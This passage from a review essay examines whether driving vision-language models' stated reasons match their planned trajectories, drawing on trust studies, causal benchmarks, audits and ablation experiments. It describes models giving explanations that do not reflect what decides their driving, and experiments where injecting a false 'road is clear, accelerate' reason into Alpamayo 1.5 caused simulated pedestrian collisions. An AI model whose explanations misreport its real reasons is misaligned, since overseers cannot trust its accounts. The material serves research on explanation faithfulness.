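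Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should judge driving reasoning by its connection to action, "not by textual coherence alone". Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) agree in *CausalDriveBench* that a fluent explanation is not evidence of causal understanding.

### What drivers and passengers respond to

Researchers can also study how explanations affect people in the car. *Why did my car just do that?* by Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) reports an early and influential experiment in which 64 students drove a simulator for about half an hour. They steered the car themselves, but it braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard how the car would act ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and the last heard nothing.

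Drivers who heard a reason rated the car higher on a combined measure of words such as "intelligent" and "reliable", with an average of 24.3 compared with 21.4 for those who heard none, apparently out of 40. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drove over the edge of the road most often, 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. But hearing both also made drivers more anxious, which Koo and colleagues attributed to too much information at once.

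The driving result should be treated with caution, because only one of six safety measures, road-edge excursions, differed significantly. Collisions and speeding did not. The participants were also young drivers with their hands on the wheel, not passengers. Every message was true, because the experimenters had programmed both the hazards and the braking.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied wrong explanations in *What Did My Car Say?*, which they presented at a conference in 2025. They showed 232 people in the United States videos of simulated drives, with explanations on the dashboard and in speech. Each person saw nine situations three times, with identical driving but different explanations. For a car that brakes for a pedestrian, the versions were:

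- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

| Average rating (0 to 10), or choice | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
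| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The drop in confidence surprised the researchers because the car drove equally well each time. In a real car, though, the participants' reaction could be sensible. If the same network produced both the text and the driving, calling a pedestrian a cyclist might indicate a perception fault that also affects the trajectory. The same mistake by a separate explainer would not be evidence about how the car drives.

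The participants were 23.6 years old on average, and about three quarters were women. They watched videos and faced no danger. Seeing the same drive three times with different explanations probably drew their attention to the errors, so passengers who hear each explanation only once might react less strongly.

According to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted. A reason shown before the car brakes may seem more like the cause of the braking. But a separate explainer that has no effect on the plan could also display its sentence just before the car brakes.

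### Can people spot a false reason that fits?

The errors in Kaufman and colleagues' study were easy to see, because participants could look at the road and see a pedestrian where the explanation named a cyclist. Looking at the road does not expose a false reason that fits the scene. If the car slows near a visible pedestrian and the display reads "slowing for the pedestrian", the passenger cannot tell from what she sees whether the pedestrian caused the braking.

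On such a drive, the false reason should therefore raise or lower reliance on the car exactly as much as a true one would. In Koo and colleagues' experiment, drivers rated the car more highly when it gave a reason. Kaufman and colleagues' participants were more willing to rely on the car when its reason fitted the scene than when it didn't. Their study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether a fitting reason increases reliance compared with no reason. Neither experiment tested a false reason that fitted the scene, so it is an inference that such a reason would affect reliance as a true one does.

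Other evidence shows more directly that people believe such reasons. The safety driver in Motional's road test wrongly blamed a traffic cone without help from a display, and a display that agreed would presumably have made that reason even harder to doubt. Kaufman and colleagues also cite work by Cabitza and colleagues on other AI systems, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system.

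A false explanation could do harm later, when the true and false reasons lead to different actions. A passenger who has read "slowing for the pedestrian" fifty times will expect the car to slow for the next one. If the car was copying its own earlier motion each time, it may not slow for a pedestrian who appears while it is travelling at a steady speed. Comfort ratings can't show whether an explanation has given people the right expectations. A better experiment would compare how well people predict the car's next action after seeing true or false reasons.

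### Where these measures are useful

Word-overlap scores take a fraction of a second to compute, so developers can run them after every change. A sudden drop may show that a new version produces garbled or unusually long text. The scores are less suitable for comparing models with different writing styles. Xie and colleagues found that the DriveLM-trained model beat the others by a wide margin on ROUGE-L but fell behind GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 graded the meaning. They attribute most of its ROUGE-L advantage to having learned the dataset's answer template.

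Language-model judges are better for comparing descriptions of a scene, for example to check whether a model gives the right colour for a traffic light. Developers should check a sample of the judge's scores against human ratings, especially when a model writes in an unfamiliar style, and publish the judge's prompt. They could also report the model's score when it is given black images alongside its score with normal images.

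Ratings from drivers and passengers can help designers decide how long a message should be and when it should appear, and check whether people understand it in time. Designers should measure behaviour as well as comfort, because in Koo and colleagues' study the message that went with the fewest road-edge excursions also made drivers more anxious.

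## Do the stated reasons match what matters on the road?

When a model's explanation is scored against a reference sentence, the score depends on one person's choice of words. Researchers can avoid this by checking the stated reason against the road itself. But they first have to decide which things on the road matter, because a model could truthfully mention dozens of things on a street, and only a few of them affect the driving at any moment.

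*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu and colleagues, 2026) labelled what mattered in recorded scenes and asked 13 models about it. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) compared the reasons an Alpamayo model generated with automatic labels of nearby vehicles and people.

### Active, dormant and distractor objects

Chembu and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a junction. The light is green, a pedestrian is by the crossing, and another car is parked on the right. They sort visible objects into three groups:

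- Active objects affect the car now. The green light is active, because the car is driving on because of it.
- Dormant objects don't affect the car now but soon could. The pedestrian is dormant, because she would matter if she stepped onto the crossing.
- Distractors are visible but have no plausible way of affecting the car's current motion. The parked car is a distractor.

An object is active if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would be different had the object been absent for the past two seconds. It is dormant if it isn't active but could become active through a single action of its own within half a second. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers only 0.75 metres in that time, so to count as dormant she has to be close to the car's path already and show some sign of heading there. Someone standing near the crossing and facing away from the car is a distractor.

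The rules also leave out events such as a door opening on the parked car. Drivers leave room for car doors, so a "distractor" in this sense isn't always safe to ignore. The parked car counts as active if the driver is already steering wide of it.

### Three kinds of question about one junction

The questions follow Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. At the junction, they would be:

- Association: what goes together with the car driving on?
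- Intervention: what would the car do if the light turned red?
- Counterfactual: the car did drive on, but would it have done so if the light had been red?

The benchmark also has simpler "discovery" questions, such as which object is allowing the car to turn left.

Intervention and counterfactual questions sound alike, but a counterfactual answer must take into account what happened on this occasion. Suppose a car is waiting behind another car at a red light, and we ask whether it would still be waiting if the light had been green. It would if the car in front had broken down, but not if that car had stopped only for the light. Chembu and colleagues therefore carry the imagined change through to everything that depends on the light and keep the rest of the scene as it was.

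### Who decided what mattered

The scenes come from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. For each of 3,189 short samples, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted a graph showing which objects affected the car and each other. People then reviewed every graph and edited 46 percent of them. Nine in ten of the edits changed an object's causal status, most often by relabeling a cause as a distractor.

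So the language model tended to treat visible objects as causes when they weren't. Alpamayo may have the same problem, since a large model also chose the causes in most of its training text. But NVIDIA used a different model and different instructions, so the error rate may differ.

Chembu and colleagues produced 7,285 questions from a varied selection of 815 samples. About five in six are yes-or-no questions, and the rest offer four choices. An independent check of 365 questions found three wrong answers in the key. For 1,000 questions, a language model also drew a reference trajectory showing how the car should move in the changed scene. Software rejected trajectories that caused a collision or left the road, but nobody drove the ones that were kept.

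The labels are human judgements, because no one can rerun the original scene without the traffic light. Two annotators who independently labelled 50 samples agreed closely on distractors (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) and active objects (0.87). They agreed less on dormant objects (0.63), since it is often hard to say whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

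### How the models answered

Ten of the 13 models were driving VLAs and three were general-purpose vision-language models. Guessing would give 45.8 percent correct answers. The table shows seven of the models, with errors as ADE in metres:

| Model | Correct answers | Error on recorded scene | Error after an imagined intervention | Plans that barely changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general-purpose) | 70.6% | 1.79 | 3.46 | no figure |
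| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 | 5.69 | 23% |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 | 7.88 | 99% |
| UniDriveVLA | 54.9% | 0.68 | 2.90 | 42% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 | 1.97 | 17% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 | 2.70 | 34% |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 | 4.51 | 47% |

The best result, 70.6 percent, came from a model that wasn't built specifically for driving. Four driving models did worse than guessing: SimLingo, at 34.0 percent, and the last three in the table.

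A model can score below chance without having the causes backwards. The software marked unreadable answers wrong, and ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right, apparently because of the answer format. Some models also seem to have favoured one answer. Alpamayo 1.5 got 66 percent right on questions about two competing causes, but only 17 percent on questions that blamed a prominent distractor. Giving the same answer to most questions could produce this split.

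Two language models also graded the explanations that came with the answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The explanations scored lowest, averaging 0.54, on whether they gave the conditions under which an object matters. ORION's explanations averaged only 0.19 overall, even though more than half of its answers were correct.

Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the kind of model it was built from. Another driving VLA, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 points below its own base model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's reward for agreement between text and trajectory tied its reasoning too closely to ordinary driving, whereas OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers separately. They didn't retrain any model to test this. Alpamayo also learned mainly to generate a short reason before a manoeuvre, so its low quiz score may partly reflect a lost ability to answer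 questions. The score doesn't show how often the reasons Alpamayo gives while driving are wrong.

### Do better answers go with better plans?

Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are "statistically decoupled". Their main evidence is a correlation of −0.1 between a model's share of correct answers and its trajectory error. But they measured that error on the recorded scenes, not on the counterfactual ones.

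The paper reports no correlation between answer quality and planning error for the imagined changes, but its published averages give correlations of about 0.30 for interventions and 0.67 for counterfactuals. So models that answered better tended to plan worse in the counterfactual scenes. This doesn't mean that understanding cause and effect harms planning, because several weak models produced short, generic paths that happened to lie close to many of the reference trajectories.

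Comparing models can't show whether any one of them uses its reasoning text. Two models could both follow their text exactly while one controls its path much better. Their answers and trajectory errors would then be unrelated, even though the text determined the plan in both.

The counterfactual trajectories also don't show whether a reason that a model generated itself affects its plan. In one example, the model had to suppose that a pedestrian had stepped onto the crossing, while the camera images still showed an empty crossing. The published prompts for Alpamayo 1.5 and Cosmos-Reason-2 required a yes or no answer and a list of waypoints, but no explanation. This tests whether a model can plan for a scene it has only read about, which a driving model seldom needs to do.

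WiseAD did best on this task. It changed its plan correctly in 49 percent of cases, though it answered only 39 percent of the questions correctly.

### The masking tests

Chembu and colleagues tested the text's influence more directly in a smaller experiment late in the paper. They used one scene, in which the car is accelerating straight ahead through a green light, and replaced the reasoning text of four models with five alternatives. One warned of a pedestrian near the crossing, and another said the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. The other three called for accelerating, turning left and turning right.

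If the text determined the plan, the five trajectories would spread out like a fan. With the camera images and ego history available, they stayed bunched together in all four models. The researchers then hid the images, the ego history or both:

| What the model still received besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and ego history | No effect of the text | No effect |
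| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Ego history only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

The other two models, both general-purpose, gave unusable trajectories once the images were hidden. Removing only the text hardly changed Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory.

OpenREAD's results make sense for a model that can use its text but gives priority to the images. Alpamayo's are harder to explain. When the images and ego history were hidden, the text should have been its main source of information about the scene, but even an instruction to brake made no difference. Either its planner had learned not to use the text at all, or the replacement text never reached the planner.

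Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing the text did change Alpamayo 1.5's plans, as did Manalu and colleagues. Both groups first checked the procedure by putting the model's own text back. Chembu and colleagues describe no such check, and they judged the effect by looking at plotted curves, without giving measurements. In the main text they call their experiment an existence proof for one scene, which is about all it can show.

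### Is the text produced in parallel?

From these tests, Chembu and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that current driving VLAs produce language "in parallel with, rather than upstream of," the trajectory. If a model were designed that way, no change to its text could affect its plan.

This is true of OmniDrive, one of their ten driving models. Manalu and colleagues left it out of their own tests because its planner doesn't receive the reasoning. But it is wrong for Alpamayo 1.5, whose action expert reads vectors stored for the text, and for ORION, whose planning token can carry information from the text. It also conflicts with OpenREAD's masking results. If the text changed the trajectory when the images were hidden, there must be a path from one to the other.

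The results indicate that the text can come before the plan and still have little influence on it. On Alpamayo's own kind of driving data, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the text's meaning moved the plan 14 to 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. A model whose text has no connection to its plan needs a new design, while one whose text has little influence might need only different training.

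### An audit of 300 Alpamayo outputs

Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips and checked the reasons it generated, without asking it questions. Their headline figure, an "overall reasoning fidelity" of 42.5 percent, appears to be the plain average of two quite different scores. It therefore doesn't measure how often the text matched the scene, although they say the text matched less than half the time.

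The first score, entity fidelity, averaged 35.3 percent. Software searched the text for ten kinds of object and compared them with automatic labels of vehicles and people:

entity fidelity = kinds both mentioned and present / kinds either mentioned or judged relevant

Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, with one car ahead and another in the next lane. The model generates "slowing for the pedestrian". The pedestrian and both cars count as relevant because of where they are, but the explanation mentions only one of the three, so it scores 33 percent. A good reason would score slightly below the audit's average. The model could raise its score to 100 percent by listing all three, whether or not they affected the plan.

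The second score, action fidelity, averaged 49.6 percent. It compares the action named in the text with the model's own trajectory, so it does not measure whether the text describes the road correctly.

The hallucination rate is a better measure of false statements about the road. Mayumu and colleagues found that the text in 25 of the 282 outputs with usable labels (8.9 percent) named something that wasn't there.

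They report that entity checks succeeded for 98 percent of mentioned lead vehicles and 75 percent of crossing traffic. They also found that trajectory error was 34.5 percent higher when overall fidelity was low, which they treat as a sign that fidelity can predict unsafe plans. But busy streets could explain both the low fidelity and the higher error, because they have more objects to leave out, which lowers the entity score, and are harder to drive through.

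### Text and trajectory in the audit

Mayumu and colleagues separately report a mean consistency of 48.3 percent between the text and the trajectory, with low consistency in 53.3 percent of outputs. They don't explain how they determined these scores. About 160 of the 300 outputs must have had low consistency, but the paper reports only 78 mismatches. The other low-consistency outputs may have contained no action that the software could recognise.

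The results for particular actions are easier to interpret. The trajectory passed the check 62.1 percent of the time when the stated action was stopping and 69.0 percent when it was slowing down. In 50 of the 78 mismatches, the stated action was slowing or stopping, but the car kept going.

The rule for a stop may be too strict. It requires the planned speed to end below 0.5 m/s, and Alpamayo's plan covers only 6.4 seconds. A car that slows from 10 m/s by 1 m/s every second would still be moving at 3.6 m/s when the plan ends, so it would fail the check even though it was coming to a stop.

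The audit reports perfect consistency for keeping in lane and nudging to one side. Using the same weights, Manalu and colleagues found that when the text named a direction, the trajectory ended on that side in only 59 of 121 cases. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a nudge to the right on a road that bends left can end on the left. Because the two scoring rules give such different results, 48.3 percent shouldn't be taken as a general measure of how often the model's explanations match its driving.

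In 88 of the audit's 100 clips, changing only the random seed changed the stated reason. Some of these changes may be small differences in wording. But if one run cites a pedestrian and the next a parked van, a log with a single sentence records only one of several reasons the model might have generated.

This random variation also affects the audit's last test, in which the researchers blurred the front images and covered a tenth of their area. Both the text and the trajectory changed in 221 of 265 usable outputs, and the researchers classed these as faithful. In 38 outputs, only the trajectory changed. Since the text often changes even with clear images, many of the 221 changes could be unrelated to the blur. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) summarises another study of degraded sensor images, which looked at whether changes in the text could serve as a warning.

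### Should a reason mention every pedestrian?

The audit's most alarming finding is that 94 outputs didn't mention a pedestrian when the labels showed one nearby. Mayumu and colleagues say in the abstract that this happened in a third of "pedestrian-relevant scenes", but 94 is a third of all 282 usable outputs. Each clip produced up to three outputs, so the 94 could come from as few as 32 clips. The true miss rate is unknown because they don't report how many outputs came from scenes with a pedestrian nearby.

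"Nearby" meant within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. That area can include people walking away behind the car or chatting outside a shop. A good driver wouldn't mention them when explaining why she slowed down. NVIDIA also trained Alpamayo to link one decision to its immediate causes, not to describe everyone in view.

A better rule would use the three groups in *CausalDriveBench*, which are active, dormant and distractor. A short reason should mention an active pedestrian, and leaving her out is a serious error. It can leave out a distractor. A dormant pedestrian doesn't explain the current motion either, but she should appear in any list of risks the system monitors. The audit's 94 cases include all three groups without separating them.

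Some evidence suggests that Alpamayo leaves things out because they don't matter. In the CARLA simulator, Nguyen and colleagues had it approach a stopped car in the next lane. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the car in 99 percent of outputs from more than 20 metres away, but in only 72 percent between 10 and 20 metres, when the car no longer seemed relevant. The rate rose to 82 percent closer in. A car blocking its own lane appeared in every output at both of the longer distances.

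But some omissions in the same simulator were real errors. When a pedestrian stood in the car's lane, the two Alpamayo models left her out of 14 to 29 percent of outputs, depending on the model and distance. Neither model had trained on CARLA's images, so they may do better on real streets.

An investigator can't tell from an explanation alone why it omits a pedestrian. If the explanation is only "keeping distance to the car ahead", the model may have detected the pedestrian and treated her as irrelevant, or it may have missed her completely. A separate record of detected objects could help distinguish the two.

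### When the reason is right about the road

A single correct report of a green light could be a lucky guess, as the good scores with black images showed. If the text names the right colour at hundreds of junctions, with red and green equally common, guessing is no longer a good explanation. The network that generates the text must be receiving information about the light.

That still doesn't show what the planner used. In *CausalDriveBench*, an active object is one that affected a car driven by a person. A model can correctly name the green light as the driver's reason while basing its own plan on the car in front or its ego history.

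Mayumu and colleagues' formal definition of a faithful model has this problem. It requires that the text give no further information about the trajectory once the scene is known, a condition that a model whose planner ignores the text would also meet.

Only changing the scene can show what the planner used, but the text and the plan can respond differently to the change. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had cited, the new text no longer mentioned them, but the new trajectory didn't always match the manoeuvre described in the text.

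## Does the driving change when the reasoning is removed or rewritten?

Erasing an object from the road can change both the text and the trajectory, so it can't show whether the text itself affects the trajectory. To test that, researchers have to leave the road unchanged and remove or rewrite the text.

Three groups have removed or rewritten driving models' reasoning to see whether the driving changes, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, call the reasoning a by-product. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber call the text of Alpamayo 1.5 "strongly causal". Manalu and colleagues at KAIST tested the same model and three others and found a weak link between reasoning and driving. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group changed and how it measured the result.

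### Training with and without reasoning

Song and colleagues built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan's recordings of real drives. Each example has camera images, a chain of reasoning, a trajectory for the next three seconds, and "textual priors", which give the car's speed, past positions and route in words and numbers.

GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning. It was given the true positions of nearby objects and the trajectory the human driver later took, and was instructed to sound as if it were predicting. Human reviewers rejected only two of the 5,000 examples they checked, but as with NVIDIA's labels, they couldn't know the driver's own reason.

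The researchers then trained several copies of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, each with something left out of its examples. They tested the copies on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. The scores run from 0 to 100 and cover three seconds of driving:

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
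| Images and priors | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, with priors but no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference, even when the images were also left out. A second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, showed the same pattern. Leaving out the priors lowered the open-loop score by 38 points on average, and by 47 points in the hardest scenarios.

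In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the model without images could not detect the pedestrian, yet it scored 90.8 (open-loop), slightly more than the model with images and reasoning. If a car has been standing still for three seconds, a plan to keep standing still will usually match the recording. This is the copycat problem again, so a model can score well on this test by continuing the car's current motion. A longer test, or one with more pedestrians who appear suddenly, might have shown a difference between the models.

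Based on these results, Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning these models learn to generate is an "ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator". They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

### What equal scores leave open

If two driving models perform equally well, one with reasoning and one without, then that level of performance doesn't require reasoning. The model that had reasoning may still have used it to drive.

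The models in the table were also trained separately. The network trained without reasoning had to learn to plan from the images and priors, while the one trained with reasoning may have learned to plan partly from its text and reached the same score. A lower score without reasoning wouldn't have shown that the network uses its text to plan either, because, as with NVIDIA's research models, learning to write reasons might simply have improved the network's vision.

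To learn whether a particular model uses its text, researchers have to change the text in that model after training and keep everything else the same. Manalu and colleagues criticize the DriveMind experiments for not doing this.

Song and colleagues measured the attention weights of one trained model, a version with reasoning that had also been through reinforcement learning, while it generated the trajectory. In the last layer, 27 percent of the attention went to the priors, 19 percent to the model's own reasoning, less than 2 percent to the images and the rest to other text. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected.

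The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. A fifth of the attention is a substantial share, and in the early and middle layers the reasoning got more attention than the priors. Attention weights also can't show what would happen to the trajectory if the reasoning were different.

The other tests are more persuasive because they changed the inputs of a trained model. One test added a sideways speed to the priors, equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, that would mean 3 metres of sideways movement in three seconds, but the end of the model's planned path moved by 8.7 metres on average. In one example, the car was waiting at a red light. After the change, the model's text still gave the light and the pedestrians as reasons to stay put, but its planned path swerved.

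In another test, the researchers mirrored the car's past path, so a car that had merged from the left appeared to have merged from the right. The planned manoeuvre also changed direction, and in some cases the text still gave reasons for a left turn while the trajectory went right.

These contradictions show that the priors can override the text. They persisted even after Song and colleagues tried to improve the text by rewarding a model for naming the traffic lights, signs and road users around it. The model named more than 70 percent of them, but a false sideways speed still moved its plans by metres. A November 2026 revision of the paper describes a further test that paired the priors with images from completely different scenes, and the models still planned well by the benchmark's scores. These results don't rule out that the text makes some difference when the priors are normal.

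### How to replace a model's text

Nguyen and colleagues changed the reasoning text directly. They tested ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator, mostly on empty roads where the car had no reason to brake.

For the Alpamayo models, the researchers let the language model process the images as usual, then replaced the sentence it had generated with their own. The language model processed the new sentence one token at a time and stored new vectors for it. The action expert, the network that produces the trajectory, then received the same input as if the language model had written the new sentence itself.

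Before it plans, ORION generates three answers: a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision. The researchers replaced all three and then let the model plan.

The procedure itself could change the trajectory, so Nguyen and colleagues first put each model's own text back in. With the random numbers fixed, the Alpamayo trajectories stayed exactly the same, and ORION's differed by less than 2 millimetres. Any larger change must therefore come from the new text.

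### ORION and the repeated word

Before replacing anything, the researchers checked how well each model's text agreed with its driving. They sorted both into accelerating, holding speed or slowing down, and counted a match when the two could overlap. ORION's text matched its driving in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the situation and the distance, so someone who watched it drive and read its text would probably trust the text.

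The replacements gave a very different picture. The table shows how much farther or less far ORION planned to travel in the next three seconds, averaged over nine runs on a city street:

| Replacement text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
| The light is red, slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
| The road is clear, accelerate | +0.17 m |
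| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same text with the words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| The word "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |

ORION planned to go slightly farther when its text called for a stop. When the plans controlled the car, the warning about a pedestrian raised the car's average speed from 6.5 to 8.2 m/s.

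The text that did make ORION slow down described a clear road with one car in the distance and recommended keeping the current speed. In one run, it shortened the plan at 81.9 percent of steps. When its words were shuffled into nonsense, it still shortened the plan at 81.4 percent of steps. Repeating the word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's descriptions of that street, shortened the plan at 90.4 percent.

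The length of the text mattered as well. Three repetitions of "depicts" made the plan longer, while 150 made it much shorter.

Changing ORION's text moved the plan, but not in ways that fit the text's meaning. So it isn't quite right to call the text epiphenomenal, as Nguyen and colleagues do, because that means it accompanies the driving without causing it. ORION is close to the badly trained model imagined earlier, which speeds up whenever its text contains "yield".

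Its high agreement between text and driving probably has a simpler source: the text and the plan have a common cause in the images.

ORION learned to drive in CARLA, so unfamiliar images can't account for its results.

### False reasons to brake

Alpamayo 1.5's text and planned speed agreed much less often. When a stopped car blocked its lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, they matched in only 13 percent of cases. Nguyen and colleagues found that the car tended to brake early and then crawl, while its text still said to slow down. At speeds of 2 to 4 m/s, its plans almost always held speed, regardless of the text.

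But replacing the text changed the plan in the direction the words called for. On the empty city street, the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average. The same sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and a sentence calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Results on a suburban street were similar.

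The researchers describe the braking effects as large because Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation, was about −1. The standard deviation measures how much the changes typically vary, so a value of −1 means that the effect was consistent, but it can still be small on the road. A car needs to brake at only about 0.17 m/s² to travel 0.35 metres less in two seconds, whereas the gentle stop in the pedestrian scene needed 2 m/s².

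The effect grew when the plans controlled the car and the false sentence stayed in place:

| Injected reason to stop | After 2 s | After 4 s | After 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | −1.6 m | −7.7 m | −14.9 m |
| Stationary car | −2.1 m | −10.2 m | −20.1 m |

After 5.9 seconds, the car given the false sentence about a stationary car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, about a third of the route. The ego history probably contributed to this gap. Once the car had slowed a little, the next plan started from a lower speed and a record of slowing down, and the sentence reduced the speed further.

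The model's own mistakes had similar effects. On the suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four of its ordinary runs, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced this text with the sentence calling for acceleration, the car finished the route every time. The false reasons had helped to stop the car, so they were at least partly faithful even though they were wrong about the road, as with the signpost mistaken for a pedestrian.

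Alpamayo 1's plans changed in the same directions but by much less. The false pedestrian shortened them by 0.04 metres and the false car by 0.07 metres.

### False reasons to keep going

A failure to stop is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary stop. Nguyen and colleagues therefore placed an obstacle in front of the simulated car and repeatedly wrote into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning that the road ahead was clear and that it should accelerate. When its reasoning was left unaltered, the model stopped for the obstacle in every run.

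| Obstacle | Result with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Collision in 4 of 4 runs |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | Collision in 3 of 4 runs |
| Stopped car filling the lane | No effect |

The researchers attribute this to visual salience, or how strongly an object stands out in the images. On their account, the false text can outweigh a small figure at the side of the road, but not a car that fills the view.

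There were too few runs for the difference between three and four collisions to be meaningful. The difference between the pedestrians and the stopped car is much less likely to be chance, but it may not be due to size. The model may have seen far more stopped cars than standing pedestrians in training, or it may recognise simulated cars more easily than simulated people. Testing a small car far away and a large group of pedestrians nearby would help to tell these explanations apart.

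The simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model, so the collisions don't show how often this would happen on a real road. They do show that the text can affect whether this model brakes for someone in its way.

### Five edits on real footage

Manalu and colleagues used driving datasets instead of the simulator. They tested the Alpamayo models on 349 events from NVIDIA's own driving recordings, which match the footage those models are designed to take as input. They tested ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, and they tested AutoVLA on both sets.

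They edited each model's text in five ways. Suppose the original was "Slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing":

- Delete removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with dots and line breaks of the same length.
- Swap inserts a decision from another scene, such as "Accelerate to keep up with the car ahead".
- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision so that it calls for something different.
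- Negate uses a fixed template to contradict it, for example by stating that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.

As mentioned earlier, they subtract the shift that a mere rewording causes. If D is the distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit in one scene is:

effect = D(trajectory after the edit, original trajectory) − D(trajectory after rewording, original trajectory)

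The table gives the average effects as ADE in metres. The last column shows how far the trajectory moved when the researchers blanked the cameras and left the text alone to follow from that:

| Model and footage | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
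| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, this fits the results with shuffled and repeated words, although the two groups used different images and edits. Telling ORION to do something else changed its plan no more than rewording did.

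Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. These changes had 14 to 19 percent as much effect as blanking its cameras, which Manalu and colleagues take as a sign of weak coupling.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the plan only 5 millimetres more than rewording it did, even though the model responds to the content of its text. That text usually agrees with the images, so deleting it may remove very little information. On an ordinary drive, the stated reason may therefore make almost no difference to the plan, although a false one could change it by introducing something the images don't show.

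ADE measures how far a trajectory moves but not in which direction. When "nudge left" becomes "nudge right" and the trajectory moves by 0.6 metres, ADE doesn't show whether it moved to the right. Nguyen and colleagues measured distance along the road, so they could tell that the car slowed when its text called for a stop. Their study complements the one that used ADE, which has realistic images but doesn't show that the plan moved the right way.

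### Erasing the object that the model cited

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the text accurately reports what influences the driving. They took scenes in which a model's text cited a particular object, such as a stopped truck, erased that object from every camera image, and had the model generate new text and a new trajectory.

Five people compared three programs for removing objects. The researchers chose the one that also erased shadows, reflections and glare, which scored 4.6 out of 5. They then discarded scenes where traces of the object remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. This left 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

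In all of them, the new text no longer mentioned the erased object. This is good evidence that these models' text depends on the images, which was in doubt for other models because they scored high even with black images. But the test is fairly easy, because any model that describes what is in view would pass.

In one example, erasing a truck from the scene changed Alpamayo 1.5's explanation but barely changed its planned trajectory. The model first generated "nudge right" because of the truck, which was stopped on the left. With the truck erased, it generated "nudge left" because of a vehicle entering from the right. Since the two trajectories were almost the same, at least one explanation can't have described what decided the path.

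Manalu and colleagues report that such mismatches occurred but not how often, and they don't give the average distance the plans moved. Those figures would show how often a cited object affected the driving. A rate of 5 percent would lead to the opposite conclusion from a rate of 60 percent about whether the text accurately reports the reasons for the driving.

### Can the end of a path show a nudge to the left?

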